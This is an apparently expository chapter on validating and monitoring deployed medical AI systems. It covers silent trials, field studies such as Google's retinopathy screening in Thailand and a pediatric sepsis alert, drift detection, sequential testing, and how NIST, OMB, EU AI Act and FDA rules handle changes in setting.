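*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original images, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans while doctors treated the children as usual. Its AUC on these scans was 0.50, and it marked all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

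The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so no test on the stored JPEGs could have exposed the problem. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

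The 0.85 may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the team tried several repairs on the same 523 kidneys. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUC was 0.91, sensitivity was 97% and specificity was 54%. The team had chosen a threshold to give 90% sensitivity, so the model was still raising more alerts than they intended, including on almost half of the unobstructed kidneys.

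A silent trial also shows how much work a system will create. The clinics' X-ray system would raise about 309 alerts a month, or 15 each working day. A one-month trial with 2,000 patients would measure the alert rate to within 1.6 percentage points, but it would include only about 40 ill patients, so the margin of error for sensitivity would be 11 points. The clinics could therefore use the stored images to estimate sensitivity and a short silent trial to check the workload, the connection to the scanners and the delay before each score arrives.

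Patients receive their usual care in a silent trial, so the risk is low. But whoever reviews the hidden alerts may find a patient whose disease the radiologist missed. The plan should state how soon someone checks for such cases and who tells the patient's doctor.

A silent trial cannot show whether the system helps. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial cannot directly establish a reduction in workload or reporting time, because nobody has used the output. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found that researchers run silent trials in very different ways and lack clear guidelines. A buyer should therefore ask what a vendor's "silent trial" measured.

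### Limited live use and controlled comparison

After a successful silent trial, a few users can start to see the output, with the old procedure still in place as a backup. If this goes well, the organisation can compare patients or sites with and without the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends the same order for tools that help doctors choose heart drugs, with a randomised trial before general use. For the clinics, the plan might be:

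| Stage | What it can show | Main risk | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy on new cases, missing images, delays, number of alerts | Nobody acts on a useful alert | Images fail to reach the system, or alerts exceed what the radiologist can read |
| Live use at one clinic | Whether the radiologist understands, ignores or works around alerts | Wrong or missing alerts affect care | Any image waits beyond the next day, or too few alerts are correct |
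| Controlled comparison | Whether ill patients get an earlier reading because of the system | One group receives worse care | Independent reviewers find clear harm or clear benefit |

The clinics should put numbers on these limits before they start. For example, they expect about 11 of the first 100 alerts to be correct, and could pause live use if three or fewer are. A system that only just met the 8% minimum would do this badly about 4% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of a problem. If they check repeatedly instead of once, they are more likely to pause a system that meets the minimum, so they need to require stronger evidence before pausing.

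A controlled comparison requires an outcome that matters to patients, such as the hours from X-ray to reading for those who are ill. Suppose this time has a standard deviation of 8 hours and the clinics want to detect an improvement of 4. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, they need

patients in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 / 4)² = 63

or 126 ill patients in total. At 2% prevalence this takes about 6,300 patients, just over three months.

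That calculation assumes that the clinics randomise individual patients, which would make the system look better than it is. One radiologist reads all the images, so moving a flagged patient up the queue pushes others down, including patients in the group without alerts. The clinics could instead switch the alerts on or off for whole days at random. This needs somewhat more patients, because waiting times on the same day tend to be similar.

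Randomised trials of AI systems are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* acknowledges, but they are no longer rare in medicine. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 of them in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* and found that 70 (81%) reported positive results on their main measure. The share of all medical AI systems that work may be lower, because developers are more likely to pay for a trial of a promising system and journals are more likely to publish a success.

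### Google's eye screening in Thailand

An early field study in Thailand shows what limited live use can reveal. The country screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google had built a system that graded the images with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

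Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The system ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

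Under the original procedure, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses believed that many of these trips were unnecessary and spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Google's researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was needed. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the model.

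The system remained accurate in the same national programme. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked each image. Specificity was about 95% for both. These figures do not measure how many patients lost a day's work because of a dark photograph.

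The fieldwork is no longer recent, and the rejection rate describes an early version of the system in 11 clinics. In a more recent study, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease. Google has licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy*, Wang (2025) announced a plan for about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years.

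### A sepsis alert in children's emergency departments

Hospitals often introduce a system everywhere at once and then compare results before and after. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) made this comparison at two emergency departments of a US children's health system. When the model's score passed a threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to hold a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient.

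| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

The model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported, once the researchers accounted for the hospital's threshold and the timing of alerts. Care still became faster. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time to antibiotics ran from 19.1 minutes faster to 0.1 minutes slower, so it barely includes no change. Children also received their first large dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner (interval 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). The fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

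The study's design can show that care changed after the alert was introduced, but not that the model caused the change. The study ran from January 2021 to April 2024, as the pandemic eased, and staffing and the mix of illnesses may have changed too. Even if the new procedure caused the change, the huddles may have mattered more than the model's predictions.

The rise in recorded sepsis may also explain part of the apparent fall in mortality. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about 915 cases, 199 fewer than it did. If the alert led staff to recognise milder cases that they would previously have missed, patients recorded as having sepsis would have been less ill on average. In the extreme case where all 199 extra patients had mild sepsis and survived, the death rate among the others would be 52/915, or 5.7%, and most of the apparent fall would come from counting more patients.

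A comparison hospital would help to separate these explanations. If the time to antibiotics also fell by 6 minutes at a similar hospital without the alert, the alert and huddles could account for only 4 of the 10 minutes. A health system with many sites could introduce the alert in a random order and use the sites still waiting as the comparison. Some sites could also hold huddles without the model, to separate its effect from that of the huddles.

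### When acting on alerts changes the results

Live data can also misrepresent a model's accuracy, because a useful alert may prevent the event it predicted. Suppose a model predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Among 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate under ordinary care, and the model flags 80 of these and 120 others. Staff treat every flagged patient, which prevents half of the deteriorations in that group. The alerts then appear to be right for only 20% of flagged patients, although 40% would have deteriorated under ordinary care.

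| | Alerts hidden | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model has not changed and patients are better off, but both measures have fallen. A model retrained on the new data without accounting for treatment would learn that these patients are at lower risk and might stop flagging them.

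Acting on alerts can also make a model look better. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons had seen the predictions, a high score might have persuaded them to operate, and the operation would have made the prediction count as correct. At the X-ray clinics, a radiologist who skims images without alerts misses 8 of the 28 ill patients the system didn't flag. If nobody finds those 8 later, they aren't counted as ill, so measured sensitivity is 172/192, or 90%, instead of 86%, even though the system hasn't detected any more disease.

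If the condition is already present when the system makes its prediction, independent labelling solves much of this problem. Radiologists who can't see the alerts could regularly label a random sample of the clinics' images, including images that triggered no alert. But labelling can't show what would have happened to patients if staff hadn't prevented their deterioration. To estimate that, the evaluator needs some comparable patients for whom nobody acted on an alert.

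The most reliable way to measure an alert's effect is to use a hold-out group, a random share of patients whose alerts stay hidden. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomisation where feasible and otherwise suggests designs that imitate it. One such design compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below. Both groups have nearly the same risk, but only patients above the threshold get an alert. This comparison estimates the alert's effect near the threshold but provides little evidence about its effect on patients with very high scores.

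The objection to a hold-out group is that it withholds help from people who need it. In the example above, measuring sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would require about 2,460 patients without alerts. Around 197 of them would deteriorate after the model had silently flagged them, and staff could have prevented about 98 of those deteriorations.

The objection to withholding alerts from some patients is weaker before anyone knows whether the alerts help. False alerts take staff away from other patients and can lead to needless treatment, so patients without alerts may be better off. An organisation that cannot install a system everywhere at once can also use the waiting sites for comparison without delaying anyone further. Both are reasons to run the controlled comparison early.

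Once a trial has shown that alerts prevent serious harm, a permanent hold-out group is hard to justify just to keep an accuracy figure up to date. The hospital could instead track the rate of deterioration among all patients, check that the inputs still arrive correctly, and run a new comparison when it has real doubt about the benefit, such as after a major change to the model. The choice is easier for the X-ray clinics, because hiding an alert there delays a reading until the next day at most, and independent labelling can measure sensitivity without hiding any alerts.

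## When a difference in setting calls for new testing

A validation result describes the setting in which the evaluator obtained it, and settings change as clinics open, scanners wear out, and vendors release new versions. Evaluators can't repeat every test after every change, so they need a rule for deciding which changes matter. A practical rule is to treat a difference as significant if it could plausibly move a result across its pass mark.

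Statistical significance does not show whether a difference will affect a system's performance. Suppose the clinics' patients are on average 0.3 years older this year than last. With 24,000 patients a year and a standard deviation of 15 years, the difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it will hardly affect the X-ray system. A new scanner model that has supplied only five images may give no statistically significant result, yet the system could fail on most images from it.

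### The distance to the pass mark

The evaluator can calculate how large a change must be to matter. Suppose the clinics add 85% overall accuracy to their written claim as a third minimum. At 2% prevalence, accuracy is almost the same as specificity, so the new minimum mainly limits false alerts.

| Result | Now | Minimum | A change that would bring it down to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 85% | Portable scanners' share of images rises from 60% to 67% |
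| Share of alerts that are correct | 11% | 8% | Prevalence falls from 2% to 1.4% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 75% | Sensitivity on portable images falls from 80% to 62% |

Accuracy can fall only slightly before it is too low, so buying a few more portable scanners could matter. But changing the scanner mix alone could not lower sensitivity to 75%, because sensitivity is 80% even on portable images.

When someone proposes a change, the evaluator can work through these steps:

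1. Compare the new setting with the written claim, line by line.
2. If the change alters the system's job or the harm an error would cause, set new pass marks.
3. Look for old cases of the kind the system will now meet. If there are none, test before use.
4. If there are some, reweight them to match the new setting and forecast each result, with a best and a worst case.
5. If the whole range is above every pass mark, record the reasoning and go ahead. Otherwise, run a local test.

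The table applies these steps to changes that an organisation usually knows about in advance. It includes the clinics' language model assistant.

| Change | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A clinic starts to X-ray children | Test before use, because there are no old cases |
| Equipment | A clinic buys another scanner of a model it already uses | Forecast from the results for that model |
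| Language | Staff begin to write to the assistant in Spanish | Test on Spanish requests |
| Task | Images without alerts will wait a week instead of a day | Set a higher minimum for sensitivity |
| Operating threshold | The clinics want fewer false alerts | Recalculate the results from the stored scores, then confirm them on fresh cases |
| Model version | The vendor replaces version 2.1 with 2.2 | Run both versions on the stored, labelled images |

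A new use doesn't always require new data. If the clinics decide that a week's wait requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, they can reject the plan at once, because they have already measured it at 86%.

A system update also takes little work to check at first, since the labels already exist and the software can score the images overnight. But testing on stored images won't show how version 2.2 handles a scanner bought after they were collected, and clinics that accept or reject one version after another on the same images are using them for tuning. The contract should require the vendor to announce every update, including changes to a model that runs on the vendor's own servers.

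A new site needs a short silent trial even when the forecast is good, because a forecast from stored images cannot reveal a faulty connection or an unexpected file format. The written claim covers only 2027, so at the end of that year the clinics have to renew it with recent evidence or stop relying on it.

### A new clinic that uses only portable scanners

Suppose a new clinic wants to join the network. It has only portable scanners, on which the system has been right 80% of the time, so the forecast is 5 points below the pass mark. The forecast for correct alerts, 7.5%, is also slightly too low. The clinics could refuse on this evidence alone. But the new clinic's scanners are more modern and its staff may take clearer images, so the system could plausibly be right more than 85% of the time there, and the clinics decide to run a local test.

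Two radiologists label the images of 200 consecutive patients, and the system is right on 166 of them, or 83%. The 95% confidence interval, about 78% to 88%, includes both the forecast of 80% and the pass mark of 85%, so the test neither confirms the problem nor rules it out. The sample would also contain only about four ill patients, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

Until the question is settled, the alerts should stay hidden at this clinic. The clinics agreed that the system passes only if the whole interval is above the minimum, and this interval is not. Hiding the alerts does little harm here because the radiologist reads every image by the next day. If the same result came from a clinic that already relied on the alerts, switching them off could also do harm, and the clinics would have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving them on.

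The next step is to look at the 34 errors, nearly all of which will be false alerts at 2% prevalence. If half come from one badly adjusted scanner, an engineer can repair it. If they come from images that score just above the threshold, a higher threshold for portable scanners may help, although the system would then miss more ill patients. Either change affects the system or its inputs, so the clinic would need to test again on a fresh sample.

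If there is nothing to repair, the clinics have to decide whether a larger test is worth the work. The table shows roughly how many new patients they would need for an 80% chance of a clear result, meaning an interval entirely on the correct side of 85%.

| True accuracy at the new clinic | New patients needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 500 |
| 83% | 2,800 |
| 88% | 900 |
| 90% | 280 |

If the new clinic X-rays 150 people a month, it will take just over three months to collect 500 patients and more than a year and a half to collect 2,800. A sensible plan is to test the system on 500 more patients, which will probably expose the problem if the old forecast was right. If the result is still unclear, the true accuracy is probably within a few points of the minimum. The clinics should agree before the test what they will do in that case. They might keep the alerts off, or accept a lower minimum if the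 radiologist has time for more false alerts. They should not lower the minimum simply because the system fell short of it.

The clinics should analyse the 500 patients separately from the first 200. If they keep adding patients to the first 200 and stop as soon as the whole interval is above 85%, each check gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A system whose accuracy is exactly 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, about a 5% chance of passing at least one of two separate tests, and a higher chance with each further test. The clinics also should not average the new result with the old forecast, because the thousands of images behind the forecast would outweigh the 200 local ones, which are the only direct evidence about this clinic.

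More testing is only one possible response. Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions state in advance what they will do when evidence does not support a claim: narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or review decisions already made. For instance, the new clinic could show alerts only for images that score far above the threshold, if a fresh test supports that narrower claim.

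### Changes that appear only in use

Some changes happen without notice. Family doctors may begin to refer healthier patients, or a software update may alter the images without the clinics' knowledge. Measure 2.4 of NIST's playbook therefore recommends automatic warnings when new inputs or predictions differ from those in pre-deployment tests. The usual signs of such changes are drift in the inputs, a changed alert rate, falling accuracy and complaints.

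The simplest tool for finding input drift is the **standardised difference**, the change in an average divided by the standard deviation. For a share that moves from p₁ to p₂, it is

standardised difference = (p₂ − p₁) / √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / 2 )

A common rule of thumb flags any standardized difference above 0.1. Unlike a p-value, this measure does not change systematically with sample size. When portable scanners' share of images rises from 60% to 67%, the difference is 0.15, so the rule catches the change that matters for accuracy. But it also flags a three-year rise in average age (0.2), which may be harmless. And it misses a fall in prevalence from 2% to 1.4%, a difference of only 0.05, even though that fall is enough to lower the share of correct alerts to the required minimum. A fixed limit of 0.1 does not account for how close each result is to its pass mark.

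Checking traits one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Portable scanners might take the same share of images as before, but now mostly of the oldest patients. To find such changes, an evaluator can train **a classifier to tell earlier cases from new ones** and measure its AUC on cases held out of training. An AUC well above 0.5 means the two groups differ.

A classifier that compares settings using raw images will often raise a false alarm, because it can detect differences that don't affect the system's performance. Zech and colleagues' network could almost always identify which hospital an X-ray came from, yet their pneumonia model did not always do significantly worse at an outside hospital. A new border around the images could let the classifier separate the two settings with an AUC of 1 without affecting any diagnosis. It is more useful to give the classifier recorded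 traits and the system's own scores, then check which of them it relies on.

The clinics can also monitor the **alert rate** without labels. They expect about 309 alerts among 2,000 patients a month. If they investigate only when the count is more than three standard deviations from that number (below 261 or above 357), chance alone will cause an alarm less than once in 25 years. The table shows what they would see after four changes.

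| Change | Alerts a month | Accuracy | Alerts that are correct | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| Prevalence falls to 1.2% | 297 | 86% | 7% | 86% |
| Doctors start to count an early form of the disease, doubling the number of ill patients | 309 | 84.6% | 13% | 50% |
| An outbreak raises prevalence to 6% | 366 | 86% | 28% | 86% |
| Every clinic switches to portable scanners | 424 | 80% | 7.5% | 80% |

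The count triggers a warning during the outbreak, when the system is working well and its alerts are more useful than before, but not when prevalence falls to 1.2% and too few alerts are correct.

The new definition of the disease is a concept shift. It changes only which patients count as ill. The patients, images and alerts are the same as before, so no tool that checks only inputs and outputs could detect the shift. The example assumes that the system flags early cases no more often than healthy patients (14%), so its sensitivity falls to 50%, the average of 86% and 14%.

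### Sequential tests on labelled cases

Detecting a concept shift requires new labels that follow the definition doctors now use. Suppose radiologists label 100 random images every month. If the clinics ran an ordinary significance test on each month's labels at the 5% level, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

A sequential test allows for repeated checks. One version, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running total that rises with each error and falls with each correct answer, but never drops below zero. To detect a fall in accuracy from 86% to 80%, the points are

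for an error: ln(0.20 / 0.14) = +0.357

for a correct answer: ln(0.80 / 0.86) = −0.072

The clinics keep a running total. For each labelled image, they add the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the outcome, correct or incorrect, at 80% accuracy and its probability at 86%. The total tends to drift back towards zero while accuracy is 86%, and to climb after a fall to 80%. If the clinics investigate when it reaches 4, they will detect such a fall after about 240 labelled images on average, or two and a half months. They will have a false alarm roughly once in 5,000 images, or about every four years. With a lower limit, they would detect the fall sooner but have more false alarms.

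The chart can still mislead. It will rise if the radiologists become stricter in their labelling, even though the system has not changed. If they keep using the old definition of the disease, the chart will not show the concept shift. Because there are only about two ill patients in every 100 images, the chart also gives little information about sensitivity. The clinics could keep a second chart for patients whose disease a doctor confirms within three months, recording whether each had an alert. That chart would be three months behind and would leave out patients whom nobody diagnosed.

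For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST staff held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The paper reports that, after deployment, the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often come late, cost a lot or never arrive, and that organisations lack agreed baselines and limits for deciding when to act.

Complaints can reveal a fault that no chart was designed to find, so someone should examine each one. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of accuracy. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A patient whose disease the system missed may never learn that the system was involved.

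### What the official rules require

None of the main official rules would tell the clinics whether 83% is good enough. They also differ in whom they bind and when.

| Rule | Whom it binds | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, Measure 2.3 and 2.5 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Available, but under revision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Not yet applicable to these systems |
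| FDA policy on planned changes | Makers of medical devices sold in the US | In use |

Measure 2.3 of the NIST framework calls for performance to be "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". Measure 2.5 calls for evidence that a system is valid and reliable, and for a record of how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which developers built it. NIST also suggests logging the inputs whenever someone tries to use the system outside its validated range.

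NIST does not define "similar". In the playbook, it asks each organisation to decide how much shift from the baseline is acceptable. In the framework, NIST (2023) leaves exact threshold values to human judgement. That is reasonable for guidance that covers uses from spam filters to surgery, but two clinics could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same scanner.

**Memorandum M-25-21.** The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets binding rules for US federal agencies. Its testing rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, health or safety. Agencies must presume that AI used for patient diagnosis is high-impact. They had until April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices for high-impact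 AI, and must stop using any system that does not comply unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules.

Agencies must test AI systems before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If an agency cannot see the model or its data, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor its test data and have the vendor report the results. The vendor could then tune the system to those test cases, so running the software on the agency's own computers is safer.

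After deployment, monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, its data or its context of use. Agencies must also plan reassessments after a "significant modification". The Office of Management and Budget defines this as an update to the system, or to the conditions or context of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. Using the system at a federal clinic with only portable scanners could well meet this definition, since the earlier result of 86% would mislead the clinic's staff. But the memorandum contains no minimum size for the effect, no pass mark and no sample size.

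Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption sets no upper limit on size or length, so a pilot could affect thousands of patients before anyone had to complete the usual tests.

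Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires data sets for high-risk systems to take into account the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, so far as the system's purpose requires it. Article 10(3) requires training, validation and testing data to be "sufficiently representative". The European Commission's *Article 10* shows that neither paragraph changed when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and providers to state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

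The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Moving an unchanged system to a new clinic would not normally qualify. Using it on portable scanners might qualify if the provider had assessed it only for fixed ones, depending on how the provider had described the intended purpose.

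The Act contains no numerical test for "sufficiently representative" or for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and have published only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

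The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays two sets of AI rules, partly because standards were missing. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to the X-ray system. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties that apply to medical AI may be narrower than the current text suggests.

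The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. The plan describes each intended change, its risks and how the manufacturer will test it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

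The FDA's planned-change policy encourages manufacturers to set tests and pass marks before they build an update. But the policy concerns changes that the manufacturer makes to the device, and it does not set a general schedule for hospitals to retest the systems they have bought. An unchanged device can perform worse if a clinic buys different scanners or begins to see healthier patients. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer evaluation.

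### Recurring local validation and its cost

Because these rules leave so much open, some researchers want every site to test a model before use and at intervals afterwards. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose this in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, arguing that success at one hospital is not enough to show that a model is safe or useful at another. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that a model that has passed many tests can still fail the next one, because patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

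The sepsis studies support this view. Epic's second model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, and testing at one hospital could not have shown which threshold the other needed. NIST also expects a "reliance on local evaluations", because current AI systems do not transfer well outside their training environment.

The main objection to new testing is its cost. If two radiologists each spend a minute on every image, labelling 9,300 images for one test of one product takes 310 hours, or nearly eight full working weeks. A small clinic with 3,000 patients a year would also need more than three years to see 9,300. By then, the clinic might have replaced its scanners and the vendor might have replaced its software. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that organisations without AI experts risk blind spots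 and overconfidence.

A small local test can also be worse evidence than a large one elsewhere. If a clinic tests a system on 200 patients and it flags three of the four who are ill, the clinic learns almost nothing about the system's sensitivity. A study of 2,000 ill patients at similar clinics would be a better guide, despite the difference in setting. External validation also helps a buyer choose between products before installing any. Youssef and colleagues are right that it cannot replace a local check, but relying on local checks alone would discard evidence that small sites cannot produce.

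Small sites can divide the work instead. Suppose ten similar clinics each label 20 random images a month, which takes the two radiologists 40 minutes in total per clinic. After a year, each clinic knows its own accuracy to within about 4.4 percentage points, and the group knows its average to within 1.4. That would let a clinic notice a large local failure and let the group notice a smaller one that affected every clinic. They could also pool their confirmed cases to check sensitivity. This works only if the clinics run the same version of the system and define the disease the same way.

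Other remedies shift the cost to organizations that can better afford it. A buyer can require the vendor to pay for independent local tests, or to supply software that draws the sample and calculates the results while the data stay at the clinic. A regional hospital or a shared platform can provide the statisticians. The vendor should not choose or label the cases, no matter who pays.

### How often to test

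Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor a system among the open questions. Workshop participants asked whether events, the calendar or both should determine the frequency, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" It is also unclear what should trigger a new evaluation, and whether evaluators should stop testing a model once more powerful ones are in use.

An organisation can test its AI system after every significant change and also set a maximum time between tests. Testing after a known change can catch problems before they do much harm, and scheduled tests can find changes that nobody noticed.

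That maximum should depend on how much harm an undetected failure could do. Suppose the X-ray system's sensitivity falls from 86% to 50% without anyone noticing. With 40 ill patients a month, it misses about 14 more each month. If the clinics test sensitivity once a year, such a failure will go undetected for six months on average, and about 86 more patients will miss an early reading. With a test every three months, the figure is about 22.

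At these clinics, a missed patient waits until the next day at most, so a yearly test combined with the monthly sample may be enough. If radiologists stopped reading the images that had no alert, those 86 people could go undiagnosed, and even a test every three months would be hard to justify.
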